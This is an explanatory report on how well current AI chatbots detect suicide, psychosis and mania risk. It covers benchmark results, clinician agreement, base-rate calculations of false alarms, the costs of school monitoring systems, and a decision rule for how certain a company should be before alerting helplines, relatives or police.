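In simulated conversations about suicide, the leading models of 2026 nearly always recognize that a user may be at risk, but they are less consistent about asking questions that would show how serious the risk is. Researchers know much less about how well these models recognize psychosis or mania, and almost all the tests use invented users.

### Recognizing a risk and asking about it

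Suppose a user writes that their family would be better off without them. A chatbot recognizes the risk if it treats this as a possible sign of suicidal thoughts, for example by expressing concern and giving the number of a crisis line. To explore the risk, it has to ask whether the user is thinking about suicide, whether they have felt like this before and what helped then, and whether anyone else knows. The answers help to distinguish a passive wish to be dead from an immediate danger.

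*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026), which appears to be the largest test of its kind, scored the two skills separately. It tested 33 models from 14 providers in 125 configurations, each a model with particular instructions and a reasoning setting. Each configuration went through the same 200 cases, in conversations of up to 20 turns with a user simulated by GPT-4o. Forty cases involved no risk. The other 160 involved suicide, self-harm, domestic violence or substance misuse, often several at once. GPT-4o also graded the transcripts, using a 47-item rubric that clinicians helped write.

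| K-Bench score (0 to 100) | Mean | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical judgment (recognizing and interpreting a risk) | 99.8 | 77.0 | 100 |
| Risk exploration (asking about it) | 79.9 | 22.1 | 93.1 |
| The two combined | 89.7 | 52.4 | 96.1 |

Claude Fable 5 had the highest combined score, and a small IBM model, Granite 4.0 H Micro, had the lowest. Almost every configuration scored near the maximum for clinical judgment, so most of the difference between them came from which questions they asked.

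A mean of 99.8 on K-Bench may show that models are very good at recognizing risk, or that the cases were easy. Of the 160 cases with some risk, 89 were imminent and only 15 were low, so K-Bench provides little evidence about how well models recognize faint signals. Its two risk scores also leave out any type of risk that is absent from a conversation. A chatbot that flagged every user as suicidal would lose no points for the false alarms, so neither score measures accuracy in the sense of both sensitivity and specificity.

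More reasoning lowered the combined score in 21 of 30 matched comparisons and raised it in 9. Instructions to act as a warm source of emotional support lowered the score in 37 of 61 comparisons and raised it in 24. However, these instructions told the models to let risk emerge in the conversation and did not authorize them to screen for it. A developer who wants a chatbot to ask about suicide may have to tell it to.

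The company Kivira Health and the ESRC Digital Good Network, a British research program, paid for K-Bench. Kivira's chief technology officer was one of the two lead researchers. The team keeps the test conversations secret so that developers can't train their models on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking them.

Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, found a similar gap with a test called VERA-MH. They generated 90 conversations between simulated users and three chatbots (GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3). Three clinicians rated each conversation on five aspects of safety, and so did GPT-4o. Of GPT-4o's 450 ratings, 98 were "high potential for harm":

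- 50 for failing to guide the user to human help properly
- 45 for failing to clarify whether the user was suicidal or safe
- 3 for overstepping an AI's limits, for instance by giving a diagnosis
- none for failing to detect the risk

In half of the 90 conversations, the chatbot detected the risk but did not clarify it. The models tested are older than the best ones in K-Bench. Spring Health, the company behind VERA-MH, ran the study and employed the clinicians.

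A chatbot can also respond to a risk without naming it. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025), 43 US therapists and trainees played fictional clients and rated 829 replies from OLMo-2-32b, an open model. Each of their messages disclosed one known risk factor for suicide. When the first message mentioned past suicidal thoughts, the model explicitly acknowledged the risk only about 27% of the time, compared with 85% for past self-injury. Yet the odds that it would recommend a specific resource, such as a crisis line, were 27 times as high after past suicidal thoughts as after hopelessness.

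It also invited the client to say more in only 14% of its replies, and did so less often as the client disclosed more. This matters for detection as well as kindness, because a user who feels dismissed may stop providing the information a detector needs. The researchers came from UL Research Institutes, a safety research organization, and Sentio University. They tested only one model, which is now old, so we can't assume the rates hold for current chatbots.

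### Telling risky messages from harmless ones

Most of these scores measure what a chatbot says, not whether it detects risk. A test of detection needs messages with and without risk, and ideally people doing the same task for comparison. In *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation*, Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues (2026) took 400 statements, some expressing suicidal thoughts and some not, and inserted them into transcripts of therapy sessions and artificial conversations, after up to 200 turns. Then 49 models and eight clinicians judged whether suicidal thoughts were present.

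The researchers measured performance with F1, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value:

F1 = 2 × sensitivity × positive predictive value ÷ (sensitivity + positive predictive value)

The clinicians' average F1 was 0.86, whether the statement came at the start or after 200 turns. For example, a clinician who found 86% of the suicidal statements and was right about 86% of those they flagged would get this score. The models got worse as the conversations grew longer, but eight of the nine proprietary models still did better than the clinicians at 200 turns.

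The content of the conversation mattered more than its length, and adversarial text caused the largest drop in performance. Repeating the instructions restored most of the lost performance in therapy transcripts (a median of 89%), but only 38% after an adversarial conversation. This supports using a separate detector that receives fresh instructions each time it checks a conversation.

The result is good evidence that strong models can match clinicians at reading a single statement. It is weaker evidence about recognizing escalating risk because the test, like K-Bench, included no questions about changes from a person's usual behavior.

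Moderate risk appears to be harder for large language models to recognize than severe risk. For *MHDash* (Zhang, Mohawk and colleagues, 2026), psychology experts labeled social media posts by level of risk, and GPT-4o turned each post into a conversation. On a test set of 150 conversations, four of six large language models identified all the severe cases, but each of the six missed 10 to 18 of the 23 moderate ones (43.5% to 78.3%). Two smaller classifiers that the team had trained for the task found 19 and 21 of the moderate cases but none of the severe ones.

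Current models may recognize risk better than these figures indicate. The newest model in the test was DeepSeek-V3, which is about two years old. The scoring also seems to require the exact category, so a model that called a moderate case severe would be counted as missing it. This may have happened often, because the language models also gave the wrong risk label to many conversations that had nothing to do with suicide. The labels describe the original posts, so some of the generated conversations may lack the sign of risk that the expert saw. The researchers, most of them at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette, name no sponsor.

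### Psychosis and mania

K-Bench, VERA-MH and MHDash have no category for psychosis or mania. K-Bench varied how coherent its simulated users were but did not score whether the chatbot noticed.

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) did include both conditions, along with depression, eating disorders, confusion and several other problems. The researchers gave 15 chatbots 112 invented cases and asked how soon each person needed care. Each case was a single long message containing all the relevant facts.

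| Care the person needed | Rated correctly | Rated too urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | 46.2% | 53.8% |
| Assessment within a week | 19.6% | 80.4% |
| Assessment within 24 to 48 hours | 52.4% | 47.6% |
| Immediate assessment | 94.4% | not possible |

The chatbots underestimated the urgency of 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%), though the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.8% to 15.9%. In all 23, they still advised an assessment within 24 to 48 hours. They overstated urgency far more often, making 763 such errors, and chatbots that missed fewer emergencies overstated urgency more. They usually ranked cases in roughly the right order, which suggests that much of the problem is where they set the thresholds between urgency levels.

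In the 23 emergencies that the chatbots missed, they often recognized that the person was deteriorating badly or could no longer protect themselves, but judged the case less urgent because the person was not suicidal or violent. A person with psychosis or mania can be in serious danger without being either. The chatbots' stated confidence was high in all 23 cases, so it did not help identify the errors.

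The test was also easier than a real conversation because its messages, with a median length of 564 words, listed the person's symptoms, how long they had lasted and how they affected the person's life. A man who no longer recognizes that he is ill will probably ask instead for help with, for example, his equations. Weilnhammer and colleagues acknowledge that people in mania or psychosis may come to a chatbot to discuss their ideas rather than their mental health, and they did not test whether a chatbot would notice this or ask about it. A grant from the UK AI Security Institute paid for the study. Microsoft, which employs two of the researchers, paid for the clinicians' ratings.

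The earlier experiment from the same group, *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, did use conversations. On average, the chatbots behaved most worryingly with simulated users in psychosis or mania, and least worryingly with those who had obsessive-compulsive disorder. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. But the experiment scored the chatbots' behavior, so it doesn't establish what they recognized.

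The same problem affects developers' figures. In October 2025, OpenAI tested an update to GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems. It reported that 92% of the replies met its standards, up from 27% for the version released in August. On suicide and self-harm, the share rose from 77% to 91%. Clinicians who compared replies judged that the updated model gave 39% fewer undesirable ones than GPT-4o on severe mental health symptoms and 52% fewer on suicide and self-harm.

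OpenAI selected conversations that were likely to go wrong, so its models probably did better in everyday use than these scores suggest. But the company also wrote the standards, chose the conversations and built the automated grader. It did not report what share of users with psychosis or mania the model recognized, or how often the model wrongly detected signs of these conditions in people who were well. Anthropic's published scores for long conversations are also based on grading replies.

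OpenAI gave further details in an addendum to GPT-5's system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks. It also promised to add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard safety tests for future models. Such tests make it easier to compare releases.

### How far clinicians agree

All of these tests need people, usually clinicians, to decide what the right answers are. In K-Bench, six clinicians, some of them trainees, rated the severity of each risk in 151 transcripts as none, low, high or imminent. At least three clinicians read each transcript.

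| Type of risk | Pairs of clinicians who chose the same severity | Automated grader matched the clinicians' consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide | 65.7% | 77.5% |
| Substance misuse | 70.9% | 83.4% |
| Domestic violence | 80.6% | 82.1% |
| Self-harm | 83.9% | 86.8% |

Two clinicians who read the same transcript therefore disagreed about the severity of suicide risk roughly a third of the time. If exactly three clinicians had rated each transcript and at least two had always agreed, they would have been unanimous on about half and split two to one on the rest.

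Most disagreements were between neighboring levels, especially high and imminent, and the difference between those two could decide whether a company tries to contact someone that night. The clinicians agreed more often (84.5%) on questions about identifying a risk. Their judgment is therefore a better standard for whether there is a risk than for how urgent it is.

Vowels and colleagues conclude that the automated grader was more consistent than the clinicians, because it matched their consensus on 94.2% of all items while pairs of clinicians agreed on 89.4%. This comparison favors the grader. A consensus is easier to match than another individual, since it leaves out the odd votes. With three raters, at least two of whom always agree, and a share p of pairs agreeing, the average clinician matches the majority this often:

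match with the majority = (1 + p) ÷ 2

For all items this gives 94.7%, almost the same as the grader. For the severity of suicide risk it gives 83%, which is better than the grader's 77.5%. The calculation flatters the clinicians a little, because each one's vote helps to decide the majority. Still, it suggests that the grader is about as good as a typical clinician overall and perhaps worse at the hardest judgment. (The 94.2% also seems to include transcripts that the team had used to tune the grader's instructions.)

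Bentley and colleagues made a fairer comparison. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.77 among their clinicians and 0.76 with the automated grader added as another rater. But when the clinicians disagreed, they most often split between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", the two ends of the scale. The automated graders also caught only 77% to 85% of the clinicians' consensus ratings of "high potential for harm", so a chatbot can look somewhat safer in an automated test than clinicians would judge it to be.

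Experts in other groups have also disagreed with one another. Pairs of clinicians in the triage study chose the same urgency 63.1% of the time, and OpenAI's experts agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of replies. When the triage researchers counted only cases that at least 75% of the clinicians called emergencies, the chatbots' miss rate rose from 5.5% to 8.1%.

Using several automated graders doesn't solve this. *HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used three graders from different companies to score 20 models on 610 mental health conversations. The leading models were statistically tied, and the graders ranked the models almost identically, so the ranking doesn't depend much on the choice of grader. But all three could share a bias, such as a preference for long, warm replies over a short, direct question.

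### Simulated users and real ones

Simulated users let researchers test every chatbot on the same dangerous situations without putting anyone in danger, but they may not behave like people who are actually at risk.

To check how realistic its simulated users were, the K-Bench team compared them with people in 50 real voice conversations with a chatbot called Amanda. Software compared snippets of about 20 words from each group and found a large overlap in meaning. But the studies that supplied the real conversations had excluded people at risk, so the team could compare them only with simulated users who had no risk either. The result shows that the simulation can imitate someone who is not in danger, but not whether its suicidal users talk like suicidal people. Short snippets also can't show whether a simulated user hesitates, changes the subject or waits as long as a real person before disclosing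 something.

On a scale from 1 to 5, clinicians gave VERA-MH's simulated users an average of 3.4 for how realistically they presented a mental health problem and 2.9 for how they communicated. The clinicians remarked that the users repeated themselves. In the other simulation by Weilnhammer's group, clinicians found 80% of exchanges at least broadly plausible and 1% clearly artificial. But these clinicians rated individual exchanges, and repetition is easier to notice in a whole conversation.

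A more serious problem is that the simulated users didn't reliably follow instructions about how much to disclose. Bentley and colleagues told them to disclose a little, a moderate amount or a lot, but the clinicians' ratings matched the instruction only 36.5% of the time, barely better than guessing among three options. The test is therefore weak evidence about guarded users, whose risk is the hardest to recognize.

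The tests are also short. K-Bench and VERA-MH allow up to 20 turns in one sitting, and the triage study allows one message. Vowels and colleagues found that some conversations ended before the chatbot could discuss every risk or make a plan. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that people can deteriorate over weeks, through lost sleep, compulsive use and withdrawal from others, without the chatbot writing anything plainly unsafe. A test that scores the last reply in a short script would miss this deterioration.

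Results from real conversations are less encouraging. *Beyond Simulations* examined 10,000 randomly selected conversations from September 2025 with Ash, a mental health chatbot. A language model flagged 576 of them for possible suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Ash's safety classifier had detected 300 of these. Clinicians read the other 276 and confirmed 45 as cases the classifier had missed.

If all 300 of the classifier's detections were correct, its sensitivity was 87% (300 of 345 cases). The true figure is probably lower, because some detections may have been false alarms and the language model may have missed cases too. In 42 of the 45 cases the classifier missed, the chatbot gave the user details of a crisis line, so a system with two separate chances to respond can do better than its classifier alone. Still, the classifier missed at least one case in eight, even in a dedicated mental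 health app, where users may state their problems more openly than people who use ChatGPT for everyday tasks.

### What happens to people afterwards

A model that agrees with clinicians reads a conversation as they would, but they may be wrong about the person. According to research that Vowels and colleagues cite, clinicians predict suicide attempts better than chance but miss many people and wrongly flag many others. Vowels and colleagues say that K-Bench measures whether a chatbot recognizes and responds to the risk a user expresses, and that it does not predict suicide attempts or self-harm.

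No published study seems to have followed chatbot users to find out whether the conversations a model flagged came before a suicide attempt, a psychotic episode or a hospital stay. Sehgal's study of real ChatGPT histories measured recent depressive symptoms, not what happened later.

*Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) is the closest attempt to measure this accuracy. It studied adults using a wellness chatbot called Sona. In its second phase, which included 650 people, Claude Opus 4.7 read each conversation after it ended and alerted a clinical team if it found signs of suicidal thoughts, self-harm or harm to others. A standard questionnaire could also trigger an alert. Over 30 days, 172 people triggered 284 alerts, 50 of them from conversations about suicidal thoughts.

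Clinicians then tried to contact and assess these 172 people but reached only 73. It is unknown whether the other 99 were in danger, so the assessments can't show how many of the alerts were justified. The clinicians also didn't assess people who triggered no alert, so the number of at-risk users the system missed is unknown. The researchers, some of whom work at the company Digital Therapeutics, present the study as a test of whether such a procedure is workable and call for more research on its effects.

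None of these tests compares a model's judgment of real conversations with what a relative noticed at the same time. About a quarter of the messages in Weilnhammer and colleagues' test are written from the perspective of someone other than the patient, such as a relative, but a language model invented both people. Those messages test whether a chatbot understands what a worried relative tells it. To test whether it would notice a change in the patient without the relative's help, researchers would need the patient's chats and the relative's account from the same weeks, with consent from both.

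## How many false alarms to expect and what they cost

If OpenAI's estimate is roughly right, a detector that checks everyone who uses ChatGPT in a given week would need to find about one person in 670. Even a very accurate detector would flag more people who are fine, by mistake, than people in danger, because so many more people are fine.

Suppose 900 million people use ChatGPT in a week and 0.15% of them, or 1.35 million, are at risk. The 0.15% is OpenAI's estimate for possible suicidal planning or intent, which is only a rough stand-in for the true base rate. Suppose also that a detector has 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity. Neither figure is a measurement of a real system.

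- True flags: 1,350,000 × 0.95 = 1,282,500
- False alarms: 898,650,000 × 0.01 = 8,986,500
- Positive predictive value: 1,282,500 ÷ 10,269,000 ≈ 12.5%

About seven of every eight flags would be wrong, and the detector would still miss 67,500 people at risk. The next table keeps the sensitivity at 95% and varies the specificity. Its last column uses OpenAI's 0.07% estimate for possible signs of psychosis or mania.

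| Specificity | False alarms per week | Correct flags, suicide risk | Correct flags, psychosis or mania |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 45 million | 2.8% | 1.3% |
| 99% | 9 million | 12.5% | 6.2% |
| 99.9% | 0.9 million | 59% | 40% |
| 99.99% | 0.09 million | 93% | 87% |

Sensitivity hardly affects these percentages. Even if a detector with 99% specificity found every person at risk, only 13% of its alarms would be correct.

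It is also hard to tell which row of the table a real detector belongs in. If a detector makes no mistakes on n conversations without risk, its true false alarm rate could plausibly be as high as about 3 ÷ n. To show that a detector's specificity is at least 99.9%, a company would need around 3,000 such conversations and no errors. Areias and colleagues tested their system on 163 conversations without risk, and its specificity was 85%. Its specificity would probably be much higher across all of ChatGPT, where most people ask about things like recipes and spreadsheets, but nobody has published that figure.

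False alarms also add up over time. If each week's errors were independent, a person who was never at risk would have a 41% chance of at least one false alarm in a year at 99% specificity, and a 5% chance at 99.9%. In practice the errors would be concentrated among certain people, such as crime novelists, so fewer users would be wrongly flagged, but some of them would be flagged repeatedly.

### Adding a second check

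A company can have employees read each flagged conversation before taking any other action. Suppose, again with invented figures, that these reviewers confirm 90% of the flagged people who are at risk and clear 90% of those who are not.

| | Detector alone | After human review |
|---|---|---|
| People at risk still flagged | 1,282,500 | 1,154,250 |
| People at risk missed | 67,500 | 195,750 |
| False alarms | 8,986,500 | 898,650 |
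| Positive predictive value | 12.5% | 56% |

Review removes about 8 million false alarms a week. It also nearly triples the number of people missed, because reviewers wrongly clear some people the detector had flagged.

The staffing depends on how long each conversation takes to read:

reviewers needed = flags per week × minutes per flag ÷ (60 × hours of reading per reviewer per week)

If each reviewer spends five minutes per flag and reads for 30 hours a week, 10.27 million flags would require about 28,500 reviewers. A specificity of 99.9% would reduce this to 2.18 million flags and about 6,100 reviewers. According to the Pulitzer Center, OpenAI's team is tiny and already behind. A company could review only the most alarming flags, but then no human would check the rest.

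The assumption that reviewers would clear 90% of false alarms may also be too optimistic. Reviewers see only conversations that already look dangerous, and they read the same text as the detector. If they cleared only half of the false alarms, the positive predictive value after review would be 20%.

Asking the user whether an alarm is correct takes fewer resources. *The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth* describes a school chatbot that does this. When its detector flags a message, the chatbot tells the student it is concerned and asks whether it understood correctly. If the student confirms a severe problem, the chatbot asks standard questions about severity, gives a hotline number, helps the student write a safety plan and notifies school staff. If the student says no, a clinician reads the chat within 24 hours.

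Suppose that 80% of the people at risk say yes, and so do 7% of the others (about the same rates as in the earlier novelist example). Then about 62% of those who say yes are at risk, which is slightly better than human review achieved and needs no reviewers. But if ChatGPT's staff read every denial, as Alongside does, they would have to read about 8.6 million conversations a week. A company of that size would have to accept most denials without checking them, including those from people who are at risk and afraid to say so.

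### Detecting distress and predicting suicide

These calculations concern people who show signs of risk now. Predicting who will later attempt or die by suicide is much harder, because most people with suicidal thoughts do neither.

A review of machine-learning suicide prediction, discussed below, uses a suicide rate of 0.01% a year for the general population. At that rate, about 1,700 of ChatGPT's 900 million users would die by suicide in a given week. Even if all of them were among the 1.35 million who showed signs that week, a perfect detector of those signs would flag about 780 people for each person who died. The other flags would not be false alarms in the sense used here, because someone who is planning suicide needs help whether or not they would have gone through with it, and some people survive because they got help.

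Researchers have tried to predict suicide mainly from health records. *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (2019) reviewed 17 studies of 64 models, with more than 14 million participants. Most of the models did well on overall measures of accuracy. But in most cases, no more than 1% of the people they predicted would die by suicide did so.

The health records study *Predicting suicide attempts and suicide deaths following outpatient visits* shows how a model can rank risk well and still produce mostly false alarms. Its model for mental health patients had an AUROC of 0.86 for suicide deaths, and the 5% of visits with the highest risk scores accounted for 48% of the deaths. Yet only 0.26% of the patients in that top 5% died by suicide within 90 days, while 5.4% attempted it.

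Machine learning has not solved the problem. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combined 53 studies covering 35 million records. In studies that followed patients over time, the models' positive predictive value was 6% for suicide and 17% for self-harm treated in a hospital. The models missed more than half of the people who went on to die by suicide or harm themselves. The researchers judged only three of the studies to be at low risk of bias.

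Some individual studies report much better figures, often because half of the people in their data had attempted suicide. Spittal and colleagues therefore calculated what a flag would mean in different groups if it were ten times as likely for someone who goes on to suicide or self-harm as for someone who doesn't, which is about what the better models achieve:

| Outcome within a year | Base rate | Positive predictive value |
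|---|---|---|
| Suicide, general population | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Suicide, after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 17% |
| Self-harm, after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 66% |

Even the last figure is too high for deciding what to do tonight. Far fewer suicide attempts happen in a day or a week than in a year, so the base rate over the shorter period is lower, and so is the positive predictive value.

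Clinicians don't predict suicide attempts well either. In *Prediction of suicide attempts using clinician assessment*, a study of 1,818 patients, clinicians' judgments had an AUROC of 0.67 for attempts within one month and 0.60 for attempts within six months. A human reviewer at a chatbot company, who has never met the user, is unlikely to do better. Reviewers can reasonably check whether a user is writing fiction, but they can't predict which suicidal users will make an attempt.

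Researchers disagree about what follows from figures like these. Spittal and colleagues conclude that the models are too inaccurate to screen people or to decide who gets treatment, and that hospitals should instead assess the needs of everyone who comes in after self-harm. In *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024) had already answered similar criticism from others, arguing that a low positive predictive value may be acceptable when the response to a flag is harmless and helpful. (Fazel helped develop one such model.) They added that, to their knowledge, nobody had tested whether using any suicide prediction model improves patients' outcomes.

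*Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients* (Ross, Zuromski and colleagues, 2021) estimated how accurate a model would need to be to justify the cost of treating the patients it flags. Safety planning and follow-up phone calls would be worth the money if at least 0.8% of flagged patients would otherwise attempt suicide. For a course of therapy, the threshold was 1.7%. Therapy costs about 11 times as much as the calls ($1,088 compared with $96), but the threshold only doubles, largely because therapy prevents about three times as many attempts.

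Ross and colleagues counted medical costs and years of healthy life, but not the distress of a false alarm or the harm of forcing help on someone. Leaving those out is reasonable for a phone call that a patient can decline, but it means their thresholds can't justify alerting a relative or sending the police.

### False alarms in US schools

Many American schools already run detectors on what students write. Brookings' *As surveillance grows, student privacy protections lag* cites a survey in which 88% of teachers said their school monitored students' activity in some way. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer and Bloss, 2025) examined the websites of 14 companies that sell such monitoring. Ten described using AI to flag students, and 12 monitored students around the clock. Only six had a team of human reviewers, and two offered a crisis response in which their own staff could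 contact the police.

Gaggle, whose software covers about six million students, is one of the companies that use reviewers. *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025) reports that Gaggle's algorithm sends a screenshot of anything worrying to an employee, who alerts the school if the problem might be serious. In an emergency, Gaggle calls school officials, and if no one answers, it may ask the police to check on the student.

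These companies don't publish their false alarm rates, but some school districts have records. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports that Gaggle sent more than 1,200 alerts to the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues, and over 200 came from homework. If Gaggle followed its usual procedure, this was the error rate after human review.

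The Lawrence figure is an imperfect measure of a suicide detector because the alerts also covered matters such as nudity and violence, and officials may have wrongly dismissed some students who were in trouble. Officials say the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence.

Alert rates vary widely. In Vancouver, Washington, alerts flagged nearly 2,200 students within a year, about 10% of the district's enrollment. At the district's arts school, they flagged about one in four. One student there had to explain to the principal a short story with a mildly violent scene. Young people who write fiction and poetry probably trigger more false alarms.

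The police are involved fairly often. In *Hidden Harms* (2022), a survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, 44% of teachers said that monitoring had led the police to contact students. Many teachers therefore know of a case, but the survey doesn't measure how many students the police contacted. In Polk County, Florida, the school safety program received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years, and Lurye reports that they led to 72 involuntary hospitalizations, about one for every seven alerts. It isn't clear how many of these hospitalizations involved a student in danger.

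Bryan and Lurye found no independent research showing that monitoring measurably lowers suicide rates or violence among students, so the schools' experience is better evidence of how often such systems raise alarms than of how much good they do.

### What each kind of mistake costs

A helpline message probably does very little harm when the user is fine. The novelist can ignore it and keep writing. But none of the studies above measured how people react to such messages, and someone who gets one every night may find it insulting.

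Having an employee read the conversation does more harm. With the figures used earlier, strangers would read the private conversations of nearly nine million people a week who are not at risk. Stored conversations can also leak. When reporters asked the Vancouver schools for records about Gaggle, the schools accidentally gave them access to almost 3,500 student documents with the students' names still on them. The screenshots may also have revealed to school officials that at least six students were gay, transgender or struggling with their gender identity.

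Alerting a relative can do real good or serious harm. In *Exploring Parents’ Immediate Reactions to Digital Suicide Risk Alerts*, Burke, Bettis and colleagues (2025) surveyed 217 parents who had received an alert from MMGuardian, an app that monitors children's phones. For 32%, the alert was the first sign that their child might be at risk of suicide or self-harm. Parents often felt nervous and sad and blamed themselves, but 72% said the alert had made them feel closer to their child.

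This is encouraging, but Burke and colleagues did not ask the children. They also left out 73 parents who were not concerned at all after reading the alert, because they wanted to study responses to risks that parents took seriously. Those families were the most likely to have had a false alarm, so the survey provides little evidence about how false alarms affect families. We can't calculate a false alarm rate from the 73 either, because the researchers had already screened out many unconcerned parents. In Durham, North Carolina, an advocate told the school board that an alert about self-harm had revealed a student's sexual orientation or gender identity to an unsupportive family. The board later stopped using Gaggle.

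The harm can be much greater when the police respond. In Tennessee, a 13-year-old girl made an offensive joke in a chat with classmates, and her school's monitoring software flagged it as a threat. Elsewhere, the flag might have led to a talk with a counselor, but state law required schools to report threats of mass violence to the police. According to her mother, the police arrested and strip-searched her, and she spent the night in jail. The chief executive of Gaggle, which makes the software, said the school should have treated the joke as a teachable moment.

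Canceling a false alarm doesn't always stop the response to it. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) describes a lawsuit over a system that searches school camera footage for guns. Four teenagers in Maryland allege that police officers handcuffed them at gunpoint over a bag of chips after the alert had been canceled. The system analyzes video rather than text, but a company that sends an alert about a conversation would also need a reliable way to withdraw it.

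### People who stop talking

False alarms harm the people who are flagged. Expecting to be watched can also affect everyone else, including people in danger who decide to keep quiet.

In the CDT survey, about half of students said they were not comfortable expressing their true thoughts and feelings online when they knew they were being monitored. Among students with a learning difference or physical disability, more than six in ten said so. A teenager in Oklahoma told reporters she had stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, even questions about her period. A school counselor in Vancouver said that Gaggle was good at catching suicide and self-harm, but that students found ways around it once they knew it was flagging them.

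Monitoring can also have the opposite effect. Near Seattle, a middle school student who may have been trafficked wrote messages knowing that a staff member would read them through Gaggle. A former superintendent said this was the student's way of asking for help.

Fear of what happens next seems to be a large part of why people don't disclose their symptoms. Burke and colleagues cite research in which young people kept suicidal thoughts from their parents because they feared worrying them or ending up in a hospital. Allan and colleagues describe a cycle that can occur in psychosis. A frightened person delays asking for help, gets worse and is then treated by force, which confirms the fear and makes the next disclosure harder. A false alarm could start the same cycle, since unnecessary treatment can also make patients and carers more afraid of a relapse.

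No study appears to have measured whether people tell chatbots less about suicidal thoughts after learning that a company may alert someone. If 20% of the 1.35 million people at risk stopped mentioning these thoughts, the detector would miss 256,500 people it would otherwise have found, nearly four times the 67,500 it already misses through its own errors. The chatbot would also have no chance to respond to those thoughts. Sophie Rottenberg might not have confided in ChatGPT if she had expected it to call her parents.

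### Groups that get more false alarms

Specificity can differ greatly between groups of users, and an average doesn't show this. Someone who writes "I'm dead" usually means something was funny, and a detector trained on little of a group's slang will misread it more often. If a detector has a specificity of 99% for most users but 98% for speakers of one dialect, those speakers get false alarms at twice the rate. At the same base rate, only 6.7% of their flags would be correct, compared with 12.5% for everyone else.

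This example is only an argument, because nobody seems to have measured how often suicide detectors wrongly flag speakers of different dialects. The nearest evidence comes from health records. One study in the review by Spittal and colleagues tested a model on patients of an American Indian health service. A flag raised the probability of self-harm within 90 days only from 1.9% to 2.5%, so it was nearly useless. People who went on to harm themselves were 1.3 times as likely as others to be flagged, compared with about nine times in the pooled studies that followed patients over time. But this was a single health service, and its records may differ from others in ways unrelated to culture.

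Models can also miss people in some groups, as Rai and colleagues found with depression among Black Facebook users. A company that checks only its overall accuracy could therefore give one group more false alarms and another less protection without noticing.

Flags that are equally accurate for every group can still have worse consequences for some groups than others. CDT reports that LGBTQ+ students were more likely than their peers to say they had been disciplined or contacted by the police over concerns about a crime. These self-reports don't show whether the software flagged LGBTQ+ students more often or adults treated them more harshly afterwards.

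### Too many alerts

People who receive mostly false alarms may start to ignore alarms, which is known as alert fatigue. If a reviewer reads 12 conversations an hour and one in eight is from someone at risk, the reviewer would see a real case about every 40 minutes. Seyedsalehi and Fazel do not measure alert fatigue, but they warn that suicide prediction models could cause it in clinics.

The Lawrence school superintendent acknowledged that the monitoring system Gaggle had overwhelmed staff, partly because they had too little training, according to Lawrence Journal-World's *New security system that monitors students’ computer use has ‘inundated’ district*. The report does not show that anyone missed a student in danger as a result. Researchers could test for this by adding known cases to reviewers' queues and checking whether reviewers miss more of them as the share of false alarms rises.

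Even attentive reviewers can't help if nobody has time to follow up. Vancouver's three-year contract with Gaggle cost $328,036, roughly the cost of one more counselor. Benjamin Boudreaux, who co-wrote a RAND report on school monitoring, argues that more alerts won't improve suicide prevention where there are too few counselors.

### How certain a company should be before acting

A company has to weigh false alarms against the people its detector misses. It could avoid every false alarm by never flagging anyone, but then nobody in Rottenberg's position would get help through the detector.

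Let p be the probability that a flagged person is truly at risk. Let B be the good that an action does, on average, for someone at risk, after subtracting any harm it does them. Let H be the harm it does to someone who is not at risk. Acting is better than doing nothing when the expected benefit is greater than the expected harm:

p × B > (1 − p) × H

Solving for p gives the certainty that the action requires:

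p > H ÷ (H + B)

The required certainty rises with the harm that a mistaken action would do. Here is how it works with invented values for B and H:

| Action | Harm if not at risk (H) | Benefit if at risk (B) | Required probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a helpline number | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| Alert a relative | 50 | 200 | 20% |
| Send the police | 600 | 400 | 60% |

In the first example, the detector's flags were right 12.5% of the time, which would justify a helpline message but not an alert to a relative. After human review, the figure rose to 56%, which would justify the alert but still not calling the police. Other people would choose different thresholds, and the order of the three actions is much easier to defend than the exact percentages.

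The required probability depends on B as much as on H. If a police visit frightens someone who is suicidal, it benefits them less, and if B falls to 200, the required probability rises to 75%. If the visit does people at risk as much harm as good, B is zero and no probability is high enough to justify it. An alert to a person the user has chosen probably has a lower H and a higher B than one to a relative the company picks, so the required probability would be lower.

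The rule also shows why a company can't rely only on the least intrusive action. A helpline message is easy to justify because its H is tiny, but its B may also be small. According to NPR, it is unclear whether Rottenberg ever contacted the crisis line that ChatGPT recommended. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention center at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that people who intend to die by suicide need to be connected to a trained human. It makes sense to start with a less intrusive step that provides more information, such as asking a question, and to take a more intrusive one only if the answer raises the probability enough.

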